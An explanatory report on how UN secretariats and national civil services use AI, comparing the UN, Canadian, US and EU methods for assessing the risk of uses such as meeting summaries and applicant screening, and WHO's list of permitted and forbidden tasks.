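# The use of AI inside international organisations and civil services: assessment, permitted tasks and human oversight

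## What international secretariats are and how they came to use AI

An international secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organisation such as the United Nations. They write reports, prepare meetings, translate documents, collect statistics and advise governments. They serve all the organisation's member states without taking instructions from any of them. National civil servants do much of the same work for a single government. Both groups increasingly use AI for this work, especially generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request.

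### The work AI does today

The United Nations is the best-documented case. Its spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, told reporters in November 2026 that the UN uses AI in analysis and translation, "always, always with a human in the loop" (Deen, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence at the UN*). Ian Richards, president of the staff union in Geneva, told Deen that almost everyone uses AI, mostly to process information and data or to develop apps, and that many supervisors now expect it.

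The main AI tool in the UN Secretariat, the central administration under the Secretary-General, is a generative AI chat. It had 21,000 users according to the 2026 report on the UN's technology strategy by ACABQ, the expert committee that examines UN budget and management proposals before member states decide on them. Departments that pay the licence fee can also add Microsoft's Copilot assistant to their staff's word processor, spreadsheets and messages. Advanced users may build their own chatbots that draw on a department's files, under the UN's guidance on tools (United Nations, 2025).

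Chatbots of this last kind often use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the organisation's own documents for passages that match the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The International Labour Organization's training centre runs one called AnswerMate. It is a case study in the *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024) from the Chief Executives Board (CEB), where the heads of UN organisations agree common approaches.

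Other uses are more visible to the public. UNCTAD's *Use of artificial intelligence on this website* explains that the UN trade and development body uses AI to translate its English web pages into Spanish and French, labels the translations, and keeps the English as the official version. The World Intellectual Property Organization uses AI to transcribe speech for diplomatic meetings, according to *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. Smith's *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* (2026) reports that communications teams create avatars that deliver their leaders' speeches in several languages.

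International secretariats used AI before they adopted chatbots. The UN Refugee Agency started research on AI about a decade ago, Smith writes, first to monitor public opinion as xenophobia rose after the Mediterranean migration crisis. A year later it used AI in Somalia to predict where displaced people would arrive, so it could place staff and supplies. Its lead data scientist, Rebeca Moreno Jiménez, was at first reluctant to use such tools on people, because the agency holds data on persecuted groups who wish to stay hidden. The UN International Computing Centre, which provides digital services across the UN system, used an earlier generation of AI to sift evidence of war crimes.

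Counts of UN AI projects cover more than office work. UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department, reports 406 projects in 2023 and 729 in 2024. The online hub that UN agencies opened in December 2025 started with over 750 initiatives, and slides by ITU (2026) list more than 785, from 55 entities. These numbers do not show how quickly AI use in the office has grown. The hub counts policies as well as applications, and UN entities linked 84 per cent of the 2024 projects to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, which suggests that the list is weighted towards field programmes. Two typical examples, from allAfrica's *AI for Good* (2026), are faster tuberculosis screening for gold miners in Ethiopia and the detection of methane leaks.

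Such a list leaves out individual use, such as an official pasting a forty-page report into a chat window and asking for a summary. Sameer Chauhan, who directs the computing centre, told Smith that the 700-odd projects of 2024–2025 are organisation-wide initiatives and that individual use is extra. The counts therefore mostly cover uses outside the office and largely omit the most common ones. Chauhan also said that "very few" of the pilots achieve the outcomes their sponsors expected.

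### How a secretariat differs from a civil service

A national civil servant's principal, the party they work for, is a single government, while UN staff work for 193 member states, which often want opposite things. Member states direct and fund each international organisation through its governing body, the assembly, council or board where they sit together. In the UN itself, this is chiefly the General Assembly.

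Two articles of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, keep UN staff from becoming the agents of any one state. Article 100 forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states undertake not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff under regulations that the General Assembly sets. Efficiency, competence and integrity matter most in choosing them, with due regard to recruiting from as wide a geographical range as possible. A report that leans towards one country's view therefore goes against the secretariat's purpose, whether an official or a language model introduced the bias.

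Privileges and immunities are legal protections that help keep an organisation independent by putting its archives, premises and official acts out of the reach of national authorities, including those of the host country. Article 105 of the Charter grants the UN those it needs to fulfil its purposes, and grants officials those they need to do their jobs independently. Under the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946), the UN and its property are immune from legal process unless it expressly waives that immunity, and its premises and archives are inviolable. Officials are immune for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, but the Secretary-General has a duty to waive an official's immunity where it would impede justice and where a waiver would not harm the UN's interests. A parallel convention of 1947 covers specialised agencies such as the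 World Health Organization (WHO), and agreements with host countries supplement both conventions.

A national data protection authority cannot fine the UN, and a national court cannot order it to stop using an AI tool. An international organisation therefore has to write most of the rules for AI in its secretariat itself.

The UN Secretariat also has no parliament above it in the usual sense. The General Assembly approves the budget after negotiations in its Fifth Committee, where all member states sit, but the delegates represent governments and voters do not elect them. Staff with a grievance can go to the UN Dispute Tribunal and then to the UN Appeals Tribunal. These tribunals deal with employment matters, so a refugee whom an agency's software had wrongly matched to another person's file could not bring a case there.

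The UN has six official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Delegations negotiate over single words and compare the versions, so translation is part of the political work, which it rarely is in a ministry. Some national administrations, such as Canada's and Switzerland's, also work in several languages, but usually in fewer than the UN and under one legal order.

The European Union's institutions fall between international secretariats and national civil services. They serve several member states and have 24 official languages, but they answer to a directly elected parliament and to the Court of Justice. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers them.

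Daily work in an international secretariat is much like daily work in a national ministry. Both recruit on merit, are publicly funded, keep written records, handle confidential files and owe equal treatment to the people they serve. They also buy from the same few technology companies. A ministry's trial of a drafting assistant is therefore good evidence of how the same assistant would perform in a secretariat, but much weaker evidence of what would happen after a mistake, because the routes for complaint and correction are so different.

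### Staff demand and shrinking budgets

Much of the push to use AI came from staff. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, told Smith that individual staff are "just raving" to put opportunities into practice, inside an institution with falling budgets and rising expectations. Where official tools are too expensive or slow to come, staff use public ones, which WHO calls "bring your own AI". In *Responsible AI @ WHO*, Pujari (2026) gives the spread of this practice as a reason for the agency's updated guidelines, and lists exposed data, misinformation and copyright problems among the risks.

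Managers have responded in different ways. In February 2025, the UN departments for political affairs and peace operations presented slides with rules for staff who use public generative AI tools, including a warning not to register with professional data (DPPA-DPO, 2025). Richards told Deen that by November 2026 the IT department had banned platforms such as Claude and Gemini, staff were breaking the rules to do their jobs, and some were paying for their own subscriptions. Yet Chauhan describes Copilot or Gemini as the minimum that UN organisations have available. Which tools are approved evidently varies across the UN system.

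Richards speaks for a union that criticises the job cuts, and gave no figures. But Khuloud Odeh, who is on the management side as ITU's chief information officer, similarly told Smith that AI use is hard to control and that employees are likely to experiment even without institutional support. Price is part of the explanation, since Copilot carries a fee per user on top of the standard account, which the department pays. The Secretariat has since negotiated the price of its generative AI productivity tools down by about half, according to ACABQ.

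The push from above to use AI is mostly about money. In 2025, the UN's eightieth year, Secretary-General António Guterres launched UN80, a reform programme to find efficiencies, review how the UN carries out its mandates, and restructure. On 30 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that it "largely reflects" Guterres's proposal to cut resources by 15 per cent and posts by almost 19 per cent. The overall budget, however, fell by only about 7 per cent, or $270 million, from 2025. The cut in posts is more severe, and the UN's controller told the Fifth Committee that the budget abolishes 2,900 positions.

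Unpaid dues make matters worse. On 1 December 2025 member states owed $1.586 billion, $877 million of it for that year and the rest for earlier years. The wider UN system is also shrinking. In April 2026 officials told the system's management committee that the system's workforce had shrunk by roughly 12 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and that total revenue would fall by about 21 per cent between 2024 and 2027, according to *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management* (2026) from FICSA, a federation of staff associations.

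On that account, budget cuts largely drove the contraction, and AI was introduced in the hope that fewer people could keep up the work. Dujarric says the aim is efficiency, not the elimination of jobs, but Abdellaoui (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence at UN*, disputes this for the language services. Richards says AI has not made up for the missing staff. ACABQ, which has no stake in the union's argument, found that the Secretariat had yet to present the link between its technology projects and the goals of UN80 in a form that anyone could assess.

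### The rules, and whom they bind

UN organisations share principles on AI but have no common binding rules, because WHO, ITU and the other specialised agencies each have their own founding treaty, budget and governing body. The Secretary-General chairs the Chief Executives Board (CEB) but cannot give orders to the agencies' heads. A text endorsed by the Board usually serves as guidance and becomes binding only where an organisation writes it into its own rules.

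The first such text on the internal use of AI grew out of work at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, whose member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. A working group of nearly 50 UN entities then turned it into the Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System. The CEB endorsed them in September 2022. There are ten:

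1. **Do no harm**, to individuals, groups or their surroundings.
2. **Defined purpose, necessity and proportionality**: a tool needs a legitimate aim and should go no further than that aim requires.
3. **Safety and security** over the whole life of a system.
4. **Fairness and non-discrimination**.
5. **Sustainability**, environmental, economic and social.
6. **Right to privacy, data protection and data governance**.
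7. **Human autonomy and oversight**, under which people keep the power to decide.
8. **Transparency and explainability**, so that people affected can learn that AI played a part in a decision, and why it came out as it did.
9. **Responsibility and accountability**, which must rest with people and organisations and never with the software.
10. **Inclusion and participation** of those whom a system affects.

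Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Principles were broad enough to cover it, but their drafters did not have in mind a capable language model that any official could open in a browser. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, told Smith that ChatGPT pushed the agency to look into the technology more intensively. In October 2023 the CEB's two committees, one for management and one for programmes, met together and decided to create a task force. Under its terms of reference, dated January 2024, the task force was to develop a framework for the use of AI across the system and find ways to pool skills, including by studying whether the UN could build its own generative AI platform.

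The first job produced the UN Innovation Network's *Framework for a Model Policy on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024. It outlines what each organisation's own AI policy should contain, including a procedure for rating risk. The framework offers "a common reference" that leaves room for different mandates and working conditions, and no organisation has to adopt it.

Some agencies have since written or revised their own rules. WHO's *Guidance on using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (2025) applies to all staff and contractors, on WHO devices and personal devices used for work. United Nations peacekeeping has a standard operating procedure on synthetic images, sound and video, *The Use of AI Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026). Its working instructions draw on the non-binding Principles of 2022.

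The Secretariat has been slower. A working group drafted a policy on the responsible use of AI based on the model framework, but in early 2026 officials told ACABQ that the draft was still under review and that the finishing date depended on the number and complexity of the comments received. The policy would incorporate the ten Principles and require a team from several disciplines to carry out an AI impact assessment, a documented study of a proposed use and its risks. The Secretariat's online list of Secretary-General's bulletins, which contain its most important internal rules, has no entry on AI. However, the newest bulletins listed have 2024 numbers, so a more recent policy might not appear there.

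In the meantime the Secretariat relies on operational guidelines for generative AI and on an approval process. By 30 June 2025 a group under the chief information officer had reviewed 33 pilot uses from 17 departments and offices and issued 126 active licences to developers. New technology must also pass a compulsory compliance check, which is an effective control on departments that want to build a tool but much less so on officials who use a private subscription through a browser.

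| Text | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| UN Charter (1945) | Member states; Articles 100 and 101 also govern the Secretary-General and staff |
| Convention on Privileges and Immunities (1946) | The states that have joined it, and the UN |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Nobody |
| Ten Principles (2022) | Nobody, until an organisation adopts them in its own rules |
| Model policy framework (2024) | Nobody |
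| Secretariat data protection policy (2024) | Secretariat staff, including when they use AI on personal data |
| Secretariat AI policy | Nobody while it remains a draft |
| Peacekeeping procedure on audiovisual content (2026) | The peacekeeping personnel it covers |
| WHO workplace guidance (2025) | Addressed to all staff and contractors, but as guidance |

The United Nations (2024) issued its data protection policy as a Secretary-General's bulletin. The policy binds Secretariat staff more firmly than any of the general AI texts do, although it is not about AI.

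A survey of 23 UN organisations, which Boston Consulting Group presented to the system's technology chiefs in May 2026, gives a clearer idea of how far the guidance has been adopted. Spending on AI was rising quickly, but according to the CEB's *Session Report* (2026), many organisations still lacked mature governance frameworks, clear lines of accountability and consistent oversight. Consultants have an interest in finding such gaps, and the published summary gives no percentages, but the technology chiefs did not contest the findings. They recommended a shared UN-wide baseline for AI governance and security, which each organisation would again need to adopt.

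## Assessing a proposed use and rating its risk

Organisations assess use cases rather than tools, because the same software can pose very different risks depending on where it is used. A use case is one tool applied to one task for one audience. A program that summarises public briefings poses little risk, but if it summarises a closed disciplinary hearing, one wrong sentence could damage somebody's career.

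Suppose a secretariat's technology office receives two proposals. A policy unit wants to summarise its open meetings with a generative AI tool. The human resources office wants a tool that scores job applications against the vacancy notice and recommends which to reject. Both proposals need an AI impact assessment, but the second needs a much more thorough one.

### From purpose to review

An assessment should start while the organisation can still easily change its plans. Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, federal departments fill in a questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes live, when they check that their answers describe what they built. They must consult their lawyers even earlier, before they develop or buy anything.

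The tool's sponsor first writes down what the tool is for and why it is needed. "Improve efficiency" is too vague, because nobody could tell later whether the tool had done so. For the applicant tool, a usable statement might be to cut the time from closing date to shortlist from eight weeks to four without losing qualified candidates. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, contains the main US rules. Where it requires an assessment, agencies must support the expected benefit with metrics or qualitative analysis and compare it with the existing process.

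Next, the sponsor asks whether a simpler method would do, which follows from the UN's principle of necessity and proportionality. If most unsuccessful applicants lack a required degree or language, compulsory yes-or-no questions on the application form will filter them out without a language model, and each will know why. The policy unit may find that people read only the list of decisions, which a colleague can type in five minutes. A sponsor who already has a supplier in mind will be tempted to skip this step.

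The assessors then identify who is affected, usually more people than the users. A meeting summary affects the speakers whose words it condenses and the absent colleagues who rely on it. The applicant tool affects everyone who applies, especially those whose applications no recruiter reads. It also affects member states, since a skewed tool could narrow the geographical range of recruitment. Few offices can judge all this alone. The Government of Canada recommends a team from several disciplines and has departments consult lawyers, their privacy office, and specialists in diversity and inclusion.

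Assessing harm means estimating how bad it would be, how likely it is and how many people it would affect. A hypothetical example shows why these estimates need numbers. Suppose a vacancy draws 2,000 applications, 400 of them from qualified people, and the tool wrongly recommends rejecting 5 per cent of the qualified applicants. That is 20 people per vacancy, or 1,000 a year if the organisation fills fifty such vacancies. The average may also hide differences between groups. If the tool wrongly recommends rejecting 9 of the 300 qualified applicants who write fluent English and 11 of the other 100, the error rates are 3 per cent and 11 per cent. A careless recruiter could do similar damage in one vacancy, but the software would repeat it in all fifty.

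Human rights due diligence belongs at this stage. It is the continuing work of identifying whose rights an activity could harm, preventing or reducing that harm, checking whether the measures work, and accounting for them publicly. The Secretary-General issued guidance in 2024 on applying it to the UN's use of digital technology. Unlike a corporate risk register, which records what could hurt the organisation, due diligence starts with the people affected. It therefore covers the harm to a wrongly rejected applicant who lost a fair chance at a job, even if the applicant never finds out and the organisation is almost unaffected.

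A named official, the risk owner, must then accept the risk that remains and have the authority to change or stop the tool. In practice this should be the head of the office that will use it, since a technology office cannot judge the harm a bad shortlist would do. For high-impact uses, OMB requires a signature from the person who accepts the risk and a review by someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system. The signatory must see the reviewer's comments. Any secretariat could easily adopt these requirements, which make it hard for an official who signed despite a written objection to claim later that nobody saw the problem.

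The organisation can approve the proposed use, approve it with conditions, refuse it or run a limited pilot. It records the decision with the reasons and the evidence, so that a successor or an auditor can follow them.

Under the CEB's 2024 model policy framework, the organisation reviews the assessment at least every 24 months, which is a long time for this technology. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) warns that more capable systems may overtake a pilot before it reaches full scale. A supplier can also replace the model behind a chat window without users noticing. A change in the tool or its use is therefore a better trigger for review than a fixed interval. Canadian departments must update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's function or scope changes, and US agencies must plan for reassessment after any significant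 modification.

### The four UN risk levels

The model policy framework sorts uses into four levels of risk. Assessors consider whether the use complies with the law and rules that bind the organisation, how serious and how likely any harm would be, and how many people it would affect. The risk level determines whom the sponsor must consult and who may approve the use. The framework also prohibits some uses.

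If a use breaches the organisation's legal obligations, the sponsor has to redesign it or drop it, however few people it affects. The other criteria (seriousness, likelihood and scale) are matters of degree, and good safeguards can reduce them.

The framework has no scoring rule or thresholds. It does not specify how many people a use must affect to count as large in scale, or how to rate a harm that is grave but improbable. Two assessors could therefore apply it correctly and reach different ratings. In the case of the 20 wrongly rejected applicants, one could call the harm moderate because the applicants can apply elsewhere, and another could call it serious because the error falls mostly on people who write in a second or third language.

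There are reasons to leave the thresholds undefined. The framework has to serve a refugee agency, a patent office and a weather service, and a figure that meant "many people" to one would be meaningless to another. A fixed scale can also encourage sponsors to work towards a score. But without thresholds nobody can compare ratings between agencies, and the sponsor, who wants the tool, has a large influence on the rating because they often know most about it. This matters more in the UN than in a ministry, because no national regulator will correct a rating that is too low.

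An organisation that adopts the framework can close much of the gap through its own policy. It could set a minimum risk level for tools with certain consequences, for example by placing any tool that can rule a person out for a job, a payment or protection in one of the top two levels. It could also require a second office to confirm every low rating for a tool that involves personal data.

### Canada's score

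Canada replaces much of this judgement with a scored questionnaire. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires this assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures that reduce risk. In the version dated 28 May 2026, the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation questions are worth up to 77.

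The calculation has two steps. If the mitigation score *M* is below 80 per cent of its maximum, the current score equals the raw score *R*. If it reaches 80 per cent, the department deducts 15 per cent:

- current score = *R*, if *M* / 77 is less than 0.80
- current score = 0.85 × *R*, if *M* / 77 is 0.80 or more

The department then divides the current score by 169 to get a percentage. A result of 0 to 25 per cent is Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50 is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 is Level III (high) and 76 to 100 is Level IV (very high). Higher levels bring stricter duties, including more demanding peer review and more human involvement in decisions. Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

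The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps to sort employment insurance work give a low raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The system was therefore in Level I, which required no peer review or public notice.

The method is transparent and anyone can check the sums, but it has some odd properties. Because 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6, a department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, while one with 62 gets the full 15 per cent. Questions about data can contribute 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's impact on people. The single question about the type of decision can contribute at most 8. A department that does not know an answer selects the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes a project look safer, at least until the second assessment.

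### The US category of high-impact AI

The US government uses one threshold instead of four levels. Under the OMB memo, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to employment, credit or government services.

For such uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators, provide human oversight, offer a way to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. OMB gave them 365 days, until April 2026, to comply or stop using the system. Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer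 certifies them.

OMB also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including pre-employment screening, detecting fraud against government services, and translation when the result is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision. Translating resolutions or witness statements would raise similar concerns for a secretariat. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular use, but an official has to document why.

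Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on whether the AI output is a "principal basis" for the decision. Kupor (2026) advised agencies on this in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, on behalf of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. On Kupor's reading, an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because the official's own judgement then justifies the decision. If the official merely approves the output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

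OPM wanted to correct what it saw as excessive caution. Its *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee* puts the average time to hire at 87 days and describes agencies as reading the high-impact standard too strictly. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop that they let a tool summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence the outcome, without falling under the minimum safeguards (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

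Kupor's test also has a practical difficulty. The memo expects officials to read every application in full, but the tool then saves them much less time than intended. If they read only the summaries, they save the time but the use becomes high-impact. The case for the exemption is therefore strongest when the tool is least useful, and an agency under pressure to hire faster has a reason to overstate how much its officials read.

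In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, proposes asking only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. This test would be easier to apply and would immediately cover the applicant tool. It would also cover a good deal of trivial software, so it would work best alongside graded duties like Canada's.

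### The AI Act inside the EU institutions

The AI Act binds the EU institutions, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces it there. The EDPS now describes itself as the EU's independent data protection and AI authority. It can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for most other breaches.

The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts systems from the high-risk category if they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. This exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A program that checks whether an applicant has attached a diploma might therefore qualify, but one that scores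 applicants would not, even if an official reads the files carefully afterwards.

Before a public body first uses a high-risk system of this kind, it must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The assessment covers how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it could affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if those risks materialise. Article 14 sets design requirements for human oversight.

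These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which would include the applicant tool, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay was meant to allow time for technical standards and guidelines.

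Some rules already apply to the institutions. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and include a ban on software that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety purposes. The EU's separate data protection regulation for its own institutions requires an impact assessment where the processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

### Two tools under four sets of rules

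The meeting tool and the applicant tool show how far the methods agree. The points below are illustrative and stay within Canada's current maximum for each area.

| Area | Maximum | Meeting summaries | Applicant screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 5 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 5 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 7 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 5 | 27 |
| Data | 55 | 16 | 31 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **39** | **96** |
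| Mitigation score | 77 | 40 | 60 |
| **Current score as a percentage** | | **23%** | **57%** |
| **Level** | | **I** | **III** |

Neither tool reaches 62 mitigation points, so neither gets the deduction. The meeting tool scores 39 out of 169, or 23 per cent, which places it in Level I. A Canadian department would not have to score this tool, since summarising a meeting involves no administrative decision. The applicant tool scores 96 out of 169, or 57 per cent, which places it in Level III.

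If the human resources office adds an audit trail, the mitigation score rises from 60 to 62, which is 80.5 per cent of the maximum. The current score then falls to 0.85 × 96 = 81.6, or 48 per cent, and the tool drops to Level II. The audit trail is worth having, but it does not make the tool better at recognising qualified applicants.

Under the UN framework, the meeting tool belongs near the bottom of the risk scale because participants can correct its errors, and those errors have minor consequences. The applicant tool belongs near the top because it affects thousands of people's access to work and may discriminate. These ratings depend on the assessor's judgement, so an assessor who trusted the recruiters to catch mistakes could rate the applicant tool a level lower.

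| Rules | Meeting summaries | Applicant screening |
|---|---|---|
| UN model policy framework | Near the bottom, by judgement | Near the top, by judgement |
| Canada | Level I if scored | Level III, or Level II with two more mitigation points |
| United States | Not high-impact | Presumed high-impact, unless the agency documents an exception |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |

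All four approaches rank the tools in the same order, but they differ on what can lower the applicant tool's rating. In Canada, documented safeguards can lower it. In the United States, an official's independent review can, even though OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Under the AI Act, neither would lower the rating, because the tool evaluates people. The UN framework leaves the decision to the assessor.

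The Canadian and UN methods also diverge if the unit summarises confidential talks between two delegations. The Canadian data score might rise by 8 points, which would take the total to 47, or 28 per cent, and the tool to Level II. That still seems too low for a summary that could misstate one side's offer or leak to the other. Canada's impact questions cover rights, health, economic interests, the environment and similar matters because the designers had the clients of a government service in mind, not an organisation that depends on the confidence of rival governments. The open-ended UN criteria work better here because an assessor can rate the diplomatic harm as serious even if no question mentions it. A secretariat that borrows the Canadian questionnaire, which is free to reuse, should add questions about confidentiality and impartiality between member states.

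### How well organisations do it

The best figures come from the United States, where agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI use. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses and classed 445 of these, or 12.3 per cent, as high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about testing, impact assessment, monitoring or appeals.

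That figure measures gaps in public reporting, and some agencies may have assessed their systems without reporting it. Most agencies also published their inventories before the compliance deadline of April 2026. But the systems were already in operation, and the public often could not find out whether anyone had assessed them.

Some agencies responded to the deadline by supplying more detail and others by removing the high-impact label, FedScoop reported. Agencies also listed 110 uses that fell into a presumed high-impact category but that they had decided did not qualify, about one for every four that carried the label. Many said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Brookings was able to match 207 uses that the previous administration's rules had flagged as affecting rights or safety. Under the new definition, agencies kept 175 of them in the high-impact category and downgraded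 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Some of the downgraded uses plainly affect people, such as software that helps FBI field offices prioritise threats.

Auditors have found more basic failures. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, reported that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency had published its first inventory in March, two months late, and had left out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general was right to disagree, because OMB's list names fraud detection. The agency accepted all six of the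 inspector general's recommendations.

There are no comparable figures for the UN. The Secretariat's review of pilot uses shows that a procedure exists, but not how thorough the reviews were or how many proposals failed. Consultants found unclear accountability in many UN organisations, which suggests that the UN's figures would be no better than those of US agencies.

### Whether assessments become paperwork

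Critics of impact assessment argue that it turns into form-filling, because the office that wants the tool supplies the answers and the people who might object seldom see the form. They also argue that once a label brings extra duties, staff try to avoid the label. The American record supports this criticism, especially the labels that agencies removed around the deadline. Canada's scoring could reward the same behaviour, since a department just short of 62 mitigation points has an incentive to find one more measure to report.

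Defenders reply that a written assessment gives outsiders something to challenge. Canadian departments must publish their final results in both official languages. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* draws on an interview with an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand how algorithms influence clients' cases. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's version of the study also describes how the Treasury Board team has repeatedly revised the criteria and scoring. In the loans case, the inspector general could contest the managers' view because OMB had written down its definition and list.

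The reply is convincing only where somebody outside the project reads the assessment and can act on it. Publication alone is a weak guarantee, because agencies can publish less. Friedler noticed that the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other agency, gave less detail about its safeguards in 2025 than the year before. If UN organisations added their assessments to the shared hub of AI projects, with confidential passages removed, staff unions, applicants and member states could check the ratings.

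## Deciding which tasks AI may do

A full impact assessment takes weeks, so it is impractical for small tasks such as asking a chatbot to shorten a paragraph. Organisations therefore decide in advance which everyday tasks AI may do, using lists of examples, general principles or both. The World Health Organization publishes an unusually detailed list.

### WHO's list of use cases

WHO (2026) supplements its workplace guidance with 43 numbered use cases. Each entry pairs a use WHO allows with a related one it does not, gives the reason in a sentence or two, and cites the relevant part of the guidance, such as "Cross-check the output" or "Safeguard WHO data".

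The list separates internal-facing from external-facing work. WHO counts first drafts of trip reports as internal-facing, for example, and WHO counts articles for public websites as external-facing. Some subjects, including data analysis, images and meetings, have entries on both sides. These eight entries show the range:

| Entry | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| UC003, drafting | First drafts of trip reports, briefing notes and talking points, which a person then reviews and improves | Relying solely on AI-generated content |
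| UC009, internal meetings | Transcribing and summarising with an approved tool | Transcribing confidential meetings with an unapproved tool |
| UC022, meetings that outsiders host | Letting the host use its own AI note-taker, if everyone treats what they share as public | Letting the host do so when the meeting will discuss confidential matters |
| UC019, public images | Non-realistic images and design elements, with a label | Realistic images or videos of people, places or situations |
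| UC38, disease surveillance | Detecting outbreaks in real time | Tracking individuals without their consent |
| UC37, health information | A virtual assistant that gives the public health information | Medical advice that no health professional has verified |
| UC007, IT maintenance | Predicting when IT equipment will need maintenance | Accessing or manipulating sensitive data without authorisation |
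| UC014, software help | Asking a chatbot how to do something in an application | Blindly trying its answer on sensitive or critical data |

Some entries are more useful than others. An official can use the entry on drafting to decide what to do with the next briefing note. The entry on disease surveillance covers only privacy, but an epidemiologist would also want to know whether the software may issue an alert before anyone has checked it, because a false alarm could close a border.

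The entry on outside meetings is hard to apply because staff must predict whether somebody will say something confidential. The European Commission chose a simpler rule in April 2025 and barred AI assistants from its online meetings altogether, according to heise online's *EU Commission bans AI agents in online meetings*. Participants lose some convenient notes under this rule, but staff don't have to predict what will be said.

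### Four tests behind the two columns

The answers to four questions explain most of the entries in WHO's list, although WHO does not present the list as based on a formula. Staff can ask the same questions about tasks that the list omits.

One factor in deciding which tasks AI may do is who will see the output. An official may draft an internal note with AI and then correct it, but WHO wants AI-drafted articles for the public to use verified data from its own public sources (UC024). Colleagues can ask the note's author about a figure they doubt, whereas someone who reads a figure on WHO's website may simply act on it.

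Staff also have to ask how confidential the input is. In the entry on outside meetings, the host, the tool and the task are the same in both columns, and only the sensitivity of the discussion differs.

The most common concern is whether a person can check the output before it takes effect. This is possible for a briefing note but not for live speech, which is one reason WHO restricts AI interpretation.

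Finally, it matters whether anyone can undo an error. WHO is cautious about a chatbot's software tips because users may lose data if they cannot reverse a step. Reversibility also explains why WHO is relaxed about automated calendars (UC011), since anyone can move a badly timed meeting. WHO's similar treatment of invoice processing (UC010) is harder to understand, because recovering a payment from the wrong supplier is far more difficult than moving a meeting.

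If a task would send confidential information to an outside company, that alone rules it out, because checking the output can't undo the disclosure. The other three answers can offset one another. A quick glance is enough when few people see the output and errors are easy to reverse, but somebody needs to check every line if the output is public and permanent.

WHO's public health assistant fits these tests badly because it talks directly to the public, and no professional can read each answer first. WHO allows it to give information but forbids unverified advice, and a user can go from seeking one to seeking the other in a single question. A parent who asks about the symptoms of measles wants information, but if they add that their daughter has had a rash since Tuesday, they want advice. The rule will only work if the designers build the assistant to recognise requests for advice and refer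 those users to a clinician.

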